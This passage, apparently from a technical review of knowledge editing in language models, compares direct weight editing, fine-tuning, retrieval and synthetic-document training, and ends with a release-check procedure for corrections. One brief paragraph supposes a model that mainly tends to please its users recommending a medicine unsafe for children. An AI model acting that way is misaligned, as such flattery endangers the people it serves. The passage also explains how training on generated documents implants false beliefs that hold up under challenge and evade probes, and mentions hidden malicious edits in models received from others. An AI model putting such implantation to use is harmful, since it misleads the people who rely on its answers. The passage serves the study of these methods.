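Cohen and colleagues also tried leaving the weights unchanged and putting the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that". This gave the best overall results, beating ROME by an average of 29 points on the seven-billion-parameter LLaMA model. On random facts, its relation specificity was 69.6, compared with 38.9 for ROME. The model's answers can evidently change even when its weights don't, because the sentence in the prompt can mislead it.

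Cohen and colleagues sorted 200 of ROME's failures on LLaMA and found that the model gave the old answer in only 20.5% of them. In 45% it avoided answering, with words such as "unknown", and in 34.5% it gave a different wrong answer or unrelated text. Most of the failures were therefore new damage, which a test that looks only for the old answer would miss.

Popular subjects were harder to edit consistently. On GPT-J, ROME's accuracy on logical generalisation was 53.8% for random facts and 5.5% for facts about popular subjects, probably because a model stores many more facts about a famous person that depend on the edited one. RippleEdits did not test fine-tuning, so it provides no evidence on whether neighbour-augmented fine-tuning would do better.

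### Consequences that nobody can determine

RippleEdits assumes that a rule can determine each answer. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, argue that an edit often leaves its consequences open. Suppose a model learns that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots. Both could be American, both Canadian, or both from a third country, and the edit doesn't determine which. Even an apparently simple change can have this problem. If the British prime minister no longer lives at 10 Downing Street, he or she could live in many other places.

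The edit to Ana's mother has the same difficulty. The table above keeps Ankara as Ana's birthplace, but if Clara has never left Lisbon, Ana was probably born there. Whether Ana remains Felix's daughter depends on why the record was wrong. A hospital mix-up would change both parents, but a clerical error might change only one.

People who correct a mistaken belief usually know where the new information came from, which helps them decide what else to revise. An edit such as "The Space Needle is in London" comes with no source, evidence or surrounding conversation. It could mean that someone moved the tower, that London has another tower of the same name, or that every earlier record was wrong. Each reading implies different changes to related facts. Counterfactual datasets make the ambiguity harder to resolve because their edits have no real history for a researcher to look up.

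An edit should also make many related claims more or less probable without settling whether they are true. If a model is updated with the fact that a newly discovered species is a vertebrate, the probability that the species is venomous should change, but few people could say by how much. Hase and colleagues point out that experts may reasonably disagree, and that averaging their estimates misrepresents their views if they are split into two groups.

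Hase and colleagues trained a language model from scratch on sentences about a partly artificial world in which some facts depend on others. For instance, a person's place of birth makes a certain citizenship likely. They then fitted a Bayesian model to the same sentences and used it to calculate what the language model's probabilities should be after each edit. Suppose that 90% of people born in Glasgow in this world are British (an invented figure). If an edit moves someone's birthplace to Glasgow and the sentences never mention that person's citizenship, the probability of "British" should become about 0.9, rather than staying at its old value or rising to 1.

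The edited models' probabilities consistently differed from these targets. Because the targets were exact, undetermined consequences can't explain the editing methods' failure, though they are a reason to distrust some benchmark items.

### Adding consequences to a direct edit

When an edit's consequences are clear, one remedy is to teach them to the model explicitly. *K-Edit* (Markowitz, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2025) does this for direct editing, using a knowledge graph, a database such as Wikidata that stores facts as links between things. Changing one link changes every path that includes it. Once the graph records Clara as Ana's mother, following two links from Ana leads to Eve.

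K-Edit applies the original edits with MEMIT, then reads facts about each new answer from the graph and turns them into further edits. When Rishi Sunak replaces Boris Johnson as prime minister, the graph supplies the fact that Sunak's wife is Akshata Murty. The model can probably already name Sunak's wife, so an edit stating that they are married would achieve nothing. K-Edit instead edits the model to complete "The spouse of the United Kingdom Prime Minister is" with "Akshata Murty". The prompt doesn't mention Sunak, and K-Edit treats "the United Kingdom Prime Minister" as its subject, so MEMIT changes the vector at "Minister".

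The order of the edits matters because, if the model still linked the office to Johnson when MEMIT computed the further edits, they might change its facts about Johnson's wife. Applying all the edits at once lowered accuracy from 14.5% to 12.6% on MQuAKE, a set of questions such as where the broadcaster of a television series has its headquarters. Each question requires two to four linked facts, at least one of them edited.

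On GPT-J, K-Edit scored 14.5%, compared with 8.1% for MEMIT alone and 1.6% for fine-tuning on the edits with weight decay. The unedited model answered 43.4% of the questions correctly in their original form, so K-Edit still missed most of the consequences of the edits. Prompting the model to reason step by step raised K-Edit's accuracy to 17.0%, slightly below ROME's 18.1%.

When Markowitz and colleagues removed the tested links from K-Edit's further edits, accuracy was still 11.5%, so roughly half the improvement remained. The gain therefore does not come only from memorising those links. Teaching the model some consequences of an edit seems to help it work out others.

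K-Edit did little harm to neighbouring facts. With 1,000 CounterFact edits, its locality was 79.5 and MEMIT's was 80.6, a difference within the margin of error, and K-Edit's generalisation was about two points higher. At this scale, a direct editor can teach more consequences of an edit and still preserve neighbouring facts almost as well. But K-Edit follows links only outward from the new answer, so it would teach the model that Ana's maternal grandmother is Eve, but not that Clara now has two children.

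### Fine-tuning on implied statements

Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2024), in *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability*, use the model itself to generate the consequences of a new fact. A model that can't answer a question about a new fact can often reason correctly when the fact is in its prompt. Deductive closure training prompts the model with the new fact to generate statements that follow from it, discards any inconsistent with it, and fine-tunes the model on the fact and the remaining statements. In a variant, the model first generates related facts and then combines them with the new one. If the edit makes Clara Ana's mother, the model might generate the fact that Clara's mother is Eve and infer that Eve is Ana's grandmother.

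Akyürek and colleagues tested this on Llama-2-7B with counterfactual edits from MQuAKE. The table gives the percentage of linked questions the model answered correctly. MeLLo stores the new facts outside the model and looks them up.

| Method | 10 edits | 100 edits | 1,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the edits alone | 0.7 | 6.7 | 4.1 |
| MEMIT | 11.1 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| MeLLo | 15.3 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
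| Closure training, direct implications | 20.0 | 10.7 | 8.1 |
| Closure training, both kinds of implication | 30.0 | 18.9 | 15.4 |

The figures for ten edits are uncertain, with standard errors of up to 6.7 points, but the advantage over plain fine-tuning and MEMIT persists at every size. Much of it must come from the added statements, because plain fine-tuning also uses gradient descent and does badly. K-Edit showed that adding consequences helps direct editing too, so this result, like the neighbour results, does not show that fine-tuning itself is better. A proper comparison would give both approaches the same implied statements.

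Akyürek and colleagues also tested reversals, using real parents and children. They trained the model on statements such as "Jennifer Lawrence's mother is Karen Lawrence" and then asked for Karen Lawrence's child. The model answered 2.2% of the reversed questions correctly after ordinary fine-tuning and 48.3% after closure training, but closure training lowered accuracy in the trained direction from 95.3% to 87.9%. Training on rewordings, as Gangadhar and Stratos did, would not obviously help with reversals, because every rewording gives the same subject and asks for the same answer.

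The method has two weaknesses that matter for related knowledge. If the model derives something false, training stores it as an unintended edit. If the edit doesn't settle a consequence, as with Ana's birthplace, the model trains on whichever version it happened to write. The MQuAKE experiment didn't test whether the model retained neighbouring facts, so it can't show how much harm either weakness does.

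### Documents from a world where the fact is true

Synthetic document fine-tuning, which Rowan Wang and colleagues at Anthropic described in April 2025, trains a model on thousands of generated documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, rather than on a list of short implied statements. The documents are all written as if the new fact were true. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) compared this method with prompting and direct editing on the instruction-tuned model Llama 3.3 70B. They taught the model one false fact at a time, from a set of 24.

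| Kind of fact | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane |
| Event before the model's training ended | 5 | Dustin Johnson turned down LIV Golf in 2022 |
| Event after the model's training ended | 5 | An uprising against the Assad regime failed in December 2024 |

For each fact, Slocum and colleagues started from a several-paragraph description of a world in which the fact is true, including background, supporting reasons and some implications. This addresses part of the problem Hase and colleagues raised. For example, if gravity followed an inverse cube law, the length of a year might or might not change, and the description can include the answer.

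A language model used the description to plan types of document, then came up with ideas for individual documents, and then wrote and revised them. This produced 40,000 documents for one fact, averaging about 500 tokens each, or 20 million tokens in total. Slocum and colleagues mixed in 40,000 pages of ordinary web text and trained with LoRA. For prompting, they had Claude write 20 persuasive instructions and used the one that worked best. For direct editing, they used AlphaEdit.

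They measured depth of belief in three ways. In their sense, a model believes a new fact if it treats it like the facts from its original training. The examples below use the false claim that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F, rather than 350°F.

**Generality** is whether the model uses the fact when nobody asks about it directly. Tests include writing code for a smart oven, answering questions about safety rules in commercial bakeries, and making a rough estimate that depends on how hot a bakery's ovens run, such as its maintenance budget. Prompting and document training both did well, except on egregious facts. AlphaEdit mostly failed, often teaching one aspect or consequence of a fact without the others.

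**Robustness** is whether the model keeps asserting the fact when challenged. Slocum and colleagues told the model that it had been trained on something false and should answer from first principles, asked it to find the error in a text that assumed the fact, and had another model argue against the fact over four turns. Models given the fact in a prompt often abandoned it, while models trained on documents usually kept asserting it and sometimes tried to persuade the other model. In a separate experiment with Qwen3-32B, letting the model think for up to 1,200 tokens before answering made almost no difference.

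The exceptions were mainly among the egregious facts. A model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems but could still identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. The model seems to have kept both the old and new laws, and which one it used depended on the question.

**Internal representation** refers to whether the model's vectors for the false statement resemble those for true ones. Slocum and colleagues trained probes, which are simple classifiers that use these vectors to separate true statements from false. After either prompting or document training, an ordinary probe usually classified the new fact as true and the old one as false. For a harder test, they put 20 false and 20 true facts into Llama 3.1 8B and trained probes specifically to identify the false ones. These probes identified most of them, but missed all five events from after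 the model's training had ended and three of the five from before. Even when a probe identifies a false fact, the model may still believe it, since the probe may be detecting stylistic traces of the documents.

The scores probably overstate the performance of all the methods somewhat. A language model judged whether each answer fitted the true or the false version, and Slocum and colleagues dropped ambiguous answers. For events after the end of training, the fine-tuned model declined to answer about 20% of the open-ended questions and the original model about 50%, and the scores exclude these refusals.

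Slocum and colleagues fine-tuned models on 40,000 texts each, but varied how many different prompts had produced the texts. At the least varied extreme, the texts were only paraphrases of the original description. Models trained on these paraphrases answered direct questions about as well as the others, but did much worse when they had to use the fact in a new setting. Fine-tuning on rewordings of a single sentence, as most of the editing papers do, may therefore teach a model an answer without its consequences, even when efficacy and generalisation scores are near 100.

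### How AlphaEdit received the paragraphs

AlphaEdit requires a subject, an old object and a new object, so it can't take a paragraph as input. Slocum and colleagues therefore turned each clause of a description into a separate sentence and had Claude rewrite each sentence as a replacement, such as "The optimal temperature for cake baking is" with 350°F changed to 450°F.

Many clauses fit this format badly. One said that a 2022 Kansas abortion amendment had passed by a surprisingly narrow 52% to 48%. If this is shortened to "The amendment passed by 52%–48%", it no longer identifies the amendment, so the model can't connect it with the other edits. But the full clause gives AlphaEdit a poor key, because the key comes from the last token of the subject, whose vector also carries information about everything earlier in the sentence. The edit attaches the new answer to this mixture, so it may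 not take effect when the subject appears in a different context.

Slocum and colleagues tried to get around this by writing the replacements in different ways, and found that short subjects and objects placed close together worked best. They also gave AlphaEdit several versions of each claim, but this brought no consistent gains. Given these attempts, the result is unlikely to be due to a lack of effort.

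Some details of the set-up may still have held AlphaEdit back. Slocum and colleagues describe it as changing the first feed-forward matrix of a single layer, whereas MEMIT, on which AlphaEdit builds, changes the second matrix in several layers. The description may be mistaken, but if they ran AlphaEdit that way, it was not the usual method. They also used 20,000 Wikipedia samples to estimate which directions to protect, while Fang and colleagues had used 100,000. They did not test AnyEdit, which is designed for whole passages.

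The larger imbalance is in the data. Document training used 20 million tokens of text describing the consequences of each fact in thousands of settings, while AlphaEdit received a list of sentences. The comparison is fair for someone who wants to teach a model a complicated story by any method that works, but it doesn't fairly test direct editing on the short facts that ROME and its successors were built for. It also doesn't show how much of the gap would remain if AlphaEdit received a long list of consequences too, as MEMIT does in K-Edit.

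### Depth of belief is not locality

Slocum and colleagues' three measures all test how firmly the model has learned the new fact, not how many true neighbouring facts survive. A model that learned that cakes bake at 450°F could get the top score for depth even if it also started recommending 450°F for biscuits and custard. A method that changed nothing would have perfect locality but no depth.

The success of document training therefore supports the claim that fine-tuning on rich enough data is better than direct editing at changing the facts that ought to change, but not the claim that it better preserves neighbouring knowledge. One result shows how close the two issues are. After training on the inverse cube law, the model gave different estimates of the chance of finding planets around other stars, which would be a sensible consequence if the law were true. If the training data had contained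 no astronomy beyond the law itself, a locality test might have recorded the same estimates as damage.

Slocum and colleagues included ordinary web text in the training mix to stop the model from bringing up the new fact everywhere. This text resembles the random facts that Gangadhar and Stratos added, since both train the model to keep some of its behaviour unchanged. Slocum and colleagues did not report whether the web text protected neighbouring facts, although they could have tested the same trained models with CounterFact-style questions, such as ones about other foods that bake at 350°F.

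### Side effects of training on documents

Without precautions, a model trained on thousands of documents about one subject tends to raise that subject unprompted. One of the 24 facts was that an advisory committee had unanimously backed Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS. A model trained on this fact mentioned Relyvrio when asked what to consider when choosing a career in healthcare policy. In a smaller model, Slocum and colleagues found traces of the new fact in the internal vectors even while the model processed unrelated web pages.

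Mixing in web text reduced the unprompted mentions. Starting every synthetic document with the same tag, and leaving that tag out of the loss, reduced them further. The model then learns to write such documents when it sees the tag, and is less likely to write them elsewhere. Penalising the model for departing from the original model's predictions on ordinary text also helped, though less than the tag did. With both the web text and the tag, the trained models still mentioned the subject somewhat more often than the original did.

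Training on documents can also teach a model statements that are labelled as false in those documents. Slocum and colleagues put a notice at the top of every document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. In another version, they listed the false parts. These notices weakened belief in the egregious facts but had little or no effect on the more plausible ones. The models could recognise the notice when asked whether the document was trustworthy, so they had understood it.

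The models consistently failed to believe the false facts only when the training texts were conversations that began with an instruction to pretend the fact was true. When tested without that instruction, they went back to the real fact. This is a reason to state the true version outright when adding training examples to protect a fact. A document that describes a falsehood at length and labels it false could lead a model to believe it, though Slocum and colleagues tested notices on long documents, not denials in single sentences.

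There is less evidence on whether neighbouring beliefs drift. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) cite two other 2026 reports (Nutter et al.; Højmark and Scheurer) for the claim that training on documents can degrade a model in ways unrelated to the new fact. They also note that trained models invent details to support the new fact, so a model may acquire false beliefs that weren't in the documents.

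Sutradhar and Roger's own experiments suggest that the damage has limits. They decoded the internal vectors of Qwen3-8B into words and counted terms such as "false" and "incorrect". After training on documents about one false fact, the model no longer produced these terms for that fact but still did for other false facts, so the training had not made it accept false claims in general.

It had, however, become worse at telling real things from invented ones. Sutradhar and Roger measured this with a test from Nutter and colleagues' *Grafting* (2026), which asks whether something is real or fictional and records the probability of "real". The score is

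reality separation = average *p*(real) for 24 real things − average *p*(real) for 24 fictional things

The fictional things were either famous, such as Hogwarts, or invented for the test, such as a mineral called orrenite. To use made-up figures, suppose the original model gives "real" a probability of 0.95 for real things and 0.10 for fictional ones. Separation is the difference, 0.85. If training raises the probability for fictional things to 0.50, separation falls to 0.45, even though the model still recognises real things as real. Models trained on documents about a single fact lost much of their separation. Their scores on MMLU, graduate-level science questions and school mathematics stayed within the margin of error, so the usual tests of general ability would not have revealed the problem.

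Another of Sutradhar and Roger's models kept most of its separation. They trained it on documents about many facts, each preceded by the fact it was about, so that the model would accept whatever fact a user placed in a marked part of the prompt. They credit this arrangement for the better result, but they also trained the model on documents about true facts and on ordinary instructions with the original model's own answers. They mention no such additions for the single-fact models. The added material may explain some or all of the protection, as it did in neighbour-augmented fine-tuning. Training a single-fact model with the same additions would show how much of the protection comes from them.

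## Correcting or controlling a deployed model

The right method for a deployed model depends on what the operator wants to fix. Different errors matter most when correcting one false statement about a person, updating many outdated facts, or changing an unwanted pattern of behaviour. In the first two cases, leaving the weights unchanged is a serious option.

### One false statement about a person

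ChatGPT once generated a false story in which Arve Hjalmar Holmen was accused of murdering two of his children and trying to murder the third. noyb (2025), a privacy organisation in Vienna, complained to Norway's data protection authority on his behalf. The complaint relies on Article 5(1)(d) of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's data protection law, which requires personal data to be accurate. noyb wants the authority to order OpenAI to delete the output and fine-tune its model.

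In a case like this, poor generalisation is the worst error. If an edit holds for 95% of rewordings, the other 5% still produce accusations against an innocent man. Spillover also matters, because the neighbouring facts share the relation and the old answer, so they are about people who really were convicted of murder. An edit that spread to these facts would produce denials of real convictions.

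For single edits, the CounterFact results favour ROME over fine-tuning, whether or not the fine-tuning data includes similar facts. But CounterFact always replaces one answer with another, whereas the right answer about a private person is often that the model has no information about them. An operator could supply a sentence saying so as the new answer. None of the comparisons so far tests edits that remove a claim without replacing it.

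OpenAI seems to have handled such complaints without editing weights. heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer* reports that, in an earlier case about a wrong date of birth, OpenAI said it could not correct the data and could only block certain prompts. ChatGPT no longer repeats the story about Holmen, which noyb attributes to its access to web search. Neither blocking nor searching changes the weights, so the story could return if the model answered without searching.

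OpenAI described another measure in response to a Dutch complaint about access to personal data, according to the Irish Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025). The company said its training data has no index by person, though it can search the data for a specific identifier such as an email address. It offered to filter the complainant's verified data out of future training. Filtering helps only with later models, and it can't remove a story that no training document contained.

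The law on correction is still unsettled. noyb listed Holmen's complaint as pending 20 months after filing, with the Irish authority now leading the case. The date-of-birth complaint moved from Austria to Ireland, and noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC* listed it as still pending after 19 months. Italy's authority fined OpenAI €15 million in a decision that found, among other breaches, a violation of the accuracy principle (Chiara, 2025), but the Court of Rome annulled that decision on 18 March 2026, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe*.

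An order that only required fine-tuning would not address the difficult part, which is getting neighbouring facts right. Fine-tuning on a correction alone has done this very poorly. An order would be more useful if it specified the tests the corrected model must pass rather than the method.

### Thousands of facts that keep changing

With many facts, one missed update matters less than damage that builds up across all the others. An operator can avoid changing the weights by using retrieval, which looks up relevant text for each question and adds it to the prompt. In *RAG or Learning?*, Liu, Cao and Li (2026) used events from January 2024 to October 2025 to compare retrieval with editing and fine-tuning, in models whose training data ended before 2024.

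Their questions include who was the world's richest person on 20 August 2025 (Elon Musk) and who was in March 2014 (Bill Gates). An update should add the first answer without erasing the second. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters.

| Method | Before 2024 | One date in 2024–25 | Several dates | Several sources | Unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
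| Unchanged model | 46.0 | 11.3 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 45.5 |
| ROME | 10.8 | 2.9 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 44.9 |
| MEMIT | 25.2 | 8.0 | 1.4 | 0.0 | 42.6 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 35.1 | 71.2 | 4.1 | 10.2 | 40.3 |
| Plain retrieval | 10.8 | 80.3 | 39.9 | 17.0 | 45.4 |
| Chronos | 50.5 | 92.4 | 63.8 | 61.0 | 50.6 |

ROME and MEMIT made the model perform worse than before, even on the events they were meant to add. With LoRA, the model learned most of the single-date facts, but its score on questions about the past fell by 11 points. It also did badly on questions that required combining several facts.

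Plain retrieval did even worse on questions about the past, although it changes no weights. The retrieved text was all about 2024 and 2025, and the model apparently relied on it rather than on the knowledge in its weights. Liu, Cao and Li's method, Chronos, addresses this by prompting the model to list relevant older events and sorting these and the retrieved events by date. When they removed that step from the GPT-4o version, accuracy on the past fell from 64.0% to 6.3%. The knowledge was still in the weights, but the prompt had kept the model from using it.

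The comparison somewhat favours retrieval because the retriever searched the same collection of dated facts that the questions about 2024 and 2025 came from. On the open web, the relevant page may be missing or wrong. None of the listed methods fine-tunes the model on facts it should keep as well as new ones, so neighbour-augmented fine-tuning, which does, might have lost less knowledge of earlier years.

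For facts that change by the month, the evidence favours retrieval, provided the system keeps track of dates. Where the model has to work without a lookup, fine-tuning has performed better over long streams of updates. *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* reports that LocFT-BF made 100,000 edits to a 72-billion-parameter model with an efficacy of 99.8, while general ability fell only from 64.8 to 62.5. On each of three smaller models, about 98% of 930 medical edits succeeded. Those tests did not cover neighbouring facts, which in medicine might include the dose of a similar drug. An operator would therefore need to include facts to preserve in the fine-tuning, or use a loss such as KLOD's.

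A deployed model also has to go on writing properly. Gangadhar and Stratos found a simple remedy for the damage their method did to longer texts. They gave the editing loss, *L*₁, nine tenths of the weight and spent the rest on *L*₂, an ordinary training loss on random Wikipedia text:

loss = 0.9*L*₁ + 0.1*L*₂

After 10,000 CounterFact edits, this raised fluency from 352.0 to 609.2, close to the unedited model's 622.4, and consistency from 5.2 to 29.2. The edit score fell from 86.5 to 84.8. Most operators would accept that trade-off, but they would want to know how much of the drop came from neighbouring facts.

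### Whether edits survive later training

Developers often continue training a model after correcting it, for instance to teach it a new task, and this changes the weights again. Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, measured how many edits survive this later training. They edited models with MEMIT, AlphaEdit and MEND, then fine-tuned them on reasoning questions unrelated to the edits, using LoRA, DoRA (a variant that adjusts the size and direction of the weights separately) or full fine-tuning of every weight. The table shows efficacy for 1,000 ZsRE edits.

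| Model and editor | Before later training | After LoRA | After DoRA | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 99.1 | 84.5 | 85.3 | 98.7 |
| GPT-J, AlphaEdit | 99.3 | 84.7 | 81.7 | 99.0 |
| GPT-2 XL, MEMIT | 77.9 | 43.5 | 45.2 | 81.2 |
| GPT-2 XL, AlphaEdit | 93.1 | 54.5 | 55.1 | 24.7 |
| Llama 2, MEMIT | 51.4 | 46.5 | 46.0 | 10.2 |
| Llama 2, AlphaEdit | 93.2 | 50.5 | 51.5 | 24.4 |

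Fine-tuning weakened most of the edits to some extent, but unevenly. Full fine-tuning left the edits in GPT-J almost intact but removed about three quarters of AlphaEdit's edits in Llama 2. An operator therefore can't assume that a correction will survive further training, or that further training will remove hidden malicious edits from a model received from someone else.

Cheng and colleagues suggest that AlphaEdit's edits are fragile because they are stored in little-used directions, which later training can disturb without raising its own loss. If so, using these directions protects neighbouring facts but leaves the new fact vulnerable to later training.

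In GPT-J with 10,000 MEMIT edits, LoRA fine-tuning lowered efficacy on CounterFact by 4.8 points, yet the published share of successful edits lost is 22.4%. Edits that started working only after fine-tuning can't explain the gap, because fewer than 1% had failed beforehand. The two measures may use different standards of success.

A more important doubt concerns Cheng and colleagues' conclusion that keeping the edited layers fixed during later training doesn't protect edits. For AlphaEdit on Llama 2, with 100 CounterFact edits, they report an efficacy of 98 after training all the layers, 66 after training only the edited layers and 72 after training only the others. But the 98, and the corresponding 90.55 for 1,000 edits, are identical to their DoRA results for GPT-2 XL. Their main results for Llama 2 with 100 edits are 66 with LoRA and 61 with DoRA. If the 98 is a copying error, keeping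 the edited layers fixed did help a little.

That reading would agree with the results of Wen and Zhang (2025) in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*. They edited 50 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, and then continued training it. When they trained only the layers after layer 40, the model retained the edited facts as well as the facts it had learned originally. Retention was lowest when they trained the five layers around the edit.

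Wen and Zhang also compared direct editing with fine-tuning. They edited Llama 3 by fine-tuning one layer, with ROME, or with MALMEN, which predicts the weight changes as MEND does. All the edits succeeded at first. Wen and Zhang then trained the model to follow instructions, after removing any training text that shared key words with the edits.

| How the model learned the fact | Edited facts retained | Original facts retained |
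|---|---|---|
| ROME | 37.4% | 82.4% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 63.4% | 83.1% |
| MALMEN | 81.5% | 81.7% |

Here the fine-tuned facts lasted much longer than ROME's, but on GPT-2 XL, ROME's facts lasted best when the later training consisted of short factual statements like the edits. The study also can't settle the question because it used only 50 facts and edited a different layer for each method. Neither group tested facts learned alongside neighbours or from synthetic documents. Wen and Zhang suspect that original knowledge lasts because the model was trained on it in many different forms, which would be a reason to expect facts learned from documents to last longer too.

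A correction can wear off without the old answer returning. In one of their examples, ROME changed GPT-2 XL's answer for the developer of Windows Mobile 6.5 from Microsoft to Apple, and the model gave "Apple" a probability of 0.992. After 1.2 passes through the new training data, that probability had fallen to 0.049, and the top answer was "Intel". Cheng and colleagues also saw this with an answer edited from Paris to Philadelphia, which became London after later training. Checking only whether the old error has returned would miss both cases.

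The safest routine is to keep a list of corrections and apply them again after each round of training.

### What an edit costs

Applying corrections repeatedly is practical only if each one is quick. The times below come from different machines and models, so small differences between papers mean little.

| Method | Models | Time per edit | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour-augmented fine-tuning, 10,000 edits | GPT-J | 5.8–7.2 GPU-seconds | Gangadhar and Stratos |
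| Fine-tuning with similar facts, one edit | GPT-2 XL | 1.4 seconds | Gangadhar and Stratos |
| LocFT-BF | Llama 3, Mistral, Qwen2.5 | 0.24–0.98 seconds | *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* |
| MEMIT | Llama 3, Mistral, Qwen2.5 | 8.7–11.0 seconds | *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* |
| AlphaEdit | Llama 3, Mistral, Qwen2.5 | 9.5–14.2 seconds | *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* |
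| KLOD | Llama 3, Qwen2.5 | 0.37–0.62 seconds | Jeong and colleagues |
| ROME | Llama 3, Qwen2.5 | 6.7–8.5 seconds | Jeong and colleagues |

The first figure is the full run's computing time divided by its 10,000 edits, and a little over half of that time goes to the facts to keep. Reapplying 10,000 corrections at LocFT-BF's speeds would take between 40 minutes and 2.7 hours.

An operator correcting facts about a company's products would probably spend more on preparing the training facts than on computing. Gangadhar and Stratos could draw their 200,000 facts from an existing dataset, but the operator would have to collect suitable facts and make sure they are true, or the training would teach new errors. If a person spent ten seconds on each of 200,000 facts, the checking would take about 555 hours, against 16 to 20 GPU-hours for the training. Checking a random sample would take far less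 time but let some false facts through.

KLOD and AlphaEdit don't need a list of chosen neighbours. LocFT-BF involves a search for a good layer to train. For larger models, its developers skipped this search and trained either the same layer as in the small model or one at the same relative depth.

Someone who uses a model only through a company's service can't run ROME or KLOD on it, because both require access to the weights. If the company offers fine-tuning on uploaded examples, the customer could try Gangadhar and Stratos's method, which needs only prompts and answers. Otherwise the customer has to rely on retrieval and instructions in the prompt.

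### From a corrected answer to changed behaviour

Sometimes the operator cares more about how a model acts than how it answers questions. A model may give the right oven temperature when asked and still write the wrong one into a recipe. The errors that matter most here are failing to use the new fact and using it where it doesn't belong. Slocum and colleagues' results favour training on synthetic documents, at least when the fact is plausible and the operator takes precautions against the model mentioning it unprompted.

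*EtCon* (2025) describes another approach to facts that a model has stored but doesn't use. The first stage fine-tunes a limited part of the model on the new fact. The second uses reinforcement learning on the model's own answers, so that it learns to use the fact in them. The method improved efficacy and generalisation by 35% to 50% over strong competitors when the models wrote freely and decided where to stop. This gain concerns the new fact, so an operator would still have to check that related facts were preserved.

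Even when a model uses a fact everywhere, the fact changes its behaviour only through tendencies the model already has. Suppose a model learns that a medicine is unsafe for children. If it tends to protect its users, it will warn a parent who asks about the medicine, but if it mainly tends to please them, it may recommend it anyway. Correcting the fact again won't help in that case.

Changing such a tendency means changing the model's values, and the experiments on editing provide little evidence about that. A fact such as "Haines Borough is in Alaska" has a right answer and a fairly clear set of neighbouring facts. With a value such as "Put the user's safety first", the right response depends on the situation, and nobody can list in advance everything an edit should leave unchanged.

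### A release check for one correction

Suppose a deployed model places Haines Borough in Nevada, and the operator fine-tunes it to answer Alaska.

Before training, the operator lists places that really are in Nevada and divides them at random. Reno and Elko go into the training data as facts to keep, while Las Vegas goes into the test. Generated rewordings and documents can mention Las Vegas in passing, so leaving out only the test facts, as Gangadhar and Stratos did, is not enough here. The operator searches all the training text for the names of test subjects and removes every passage that contains one. The operator also keeps the rewordings used in training out of the test.

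Next, the operator puts every test question to the old model and saves its answers. The corrected model then gets the same questions.

| Check | Example | Result wanted |
|---|---|---|
| New rewordings | "Which state would I travel to if I wanted to see Haines Borough?" | Alaska, including when unrelated text comes first |
| Held-out neighbours | "Which state is Las Vegas in?" | Nevada, as before |
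| Other places | "Which state is Boise in?" | Idaho, as before |
| Consequences | "What is the capital of the state that contains Haines Borough?" | Juneau, not Carson City |
| Free-form answers | "Plan a weekend in Haines Borough." | A plan that fits Alaska, without contradictions or repetition |
| General ability | Mathematics, translation, telling real things from invented ones | No change beyond the usual variation between runs |

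The operator has to compare the neighbour answers one by one, because newly correct answers can offset losses in the total score. If the old model knew 180 of the held-out neighbours and the corrected model still gets them all right, the true rate of damage could be as high as about 1.7% at the 95% confidence level. For a false accusation of murder, the operator would want to test thousands of rewordings rather than a few dozen.

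When testing whether an edited model can draw consequences from a new fact, the operator should count only questions that the old model answers correctly when the prompt states that fact. For example, suppose the edit teaches the model that Haines Borough is in Alaska, and the test asks for the capital of the state that contains Haines Borough. If the old model doesn't know that Juneau is the capital of Alaska, a wrong answer after the edit is no evidence against the edit.

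Both models write several free-form answers to each request, each running until the model stops on its own, and someone reads every answer in full. An answer fails if it begins with Alaska but later directs the traveller to Reno.

The operator should set the limits for each check before seeing any results. It should also run the same checks on the old model with a retrieved sentence about Haines Borough in the prompt. If that version passes, there is little reason to change the weights for this fact. If the operator releases the corrected model, it must rerun the checks after every later round of training. A test question that exposes a failure can go into the next training set, but the operator must then replace it in the test with a new one.
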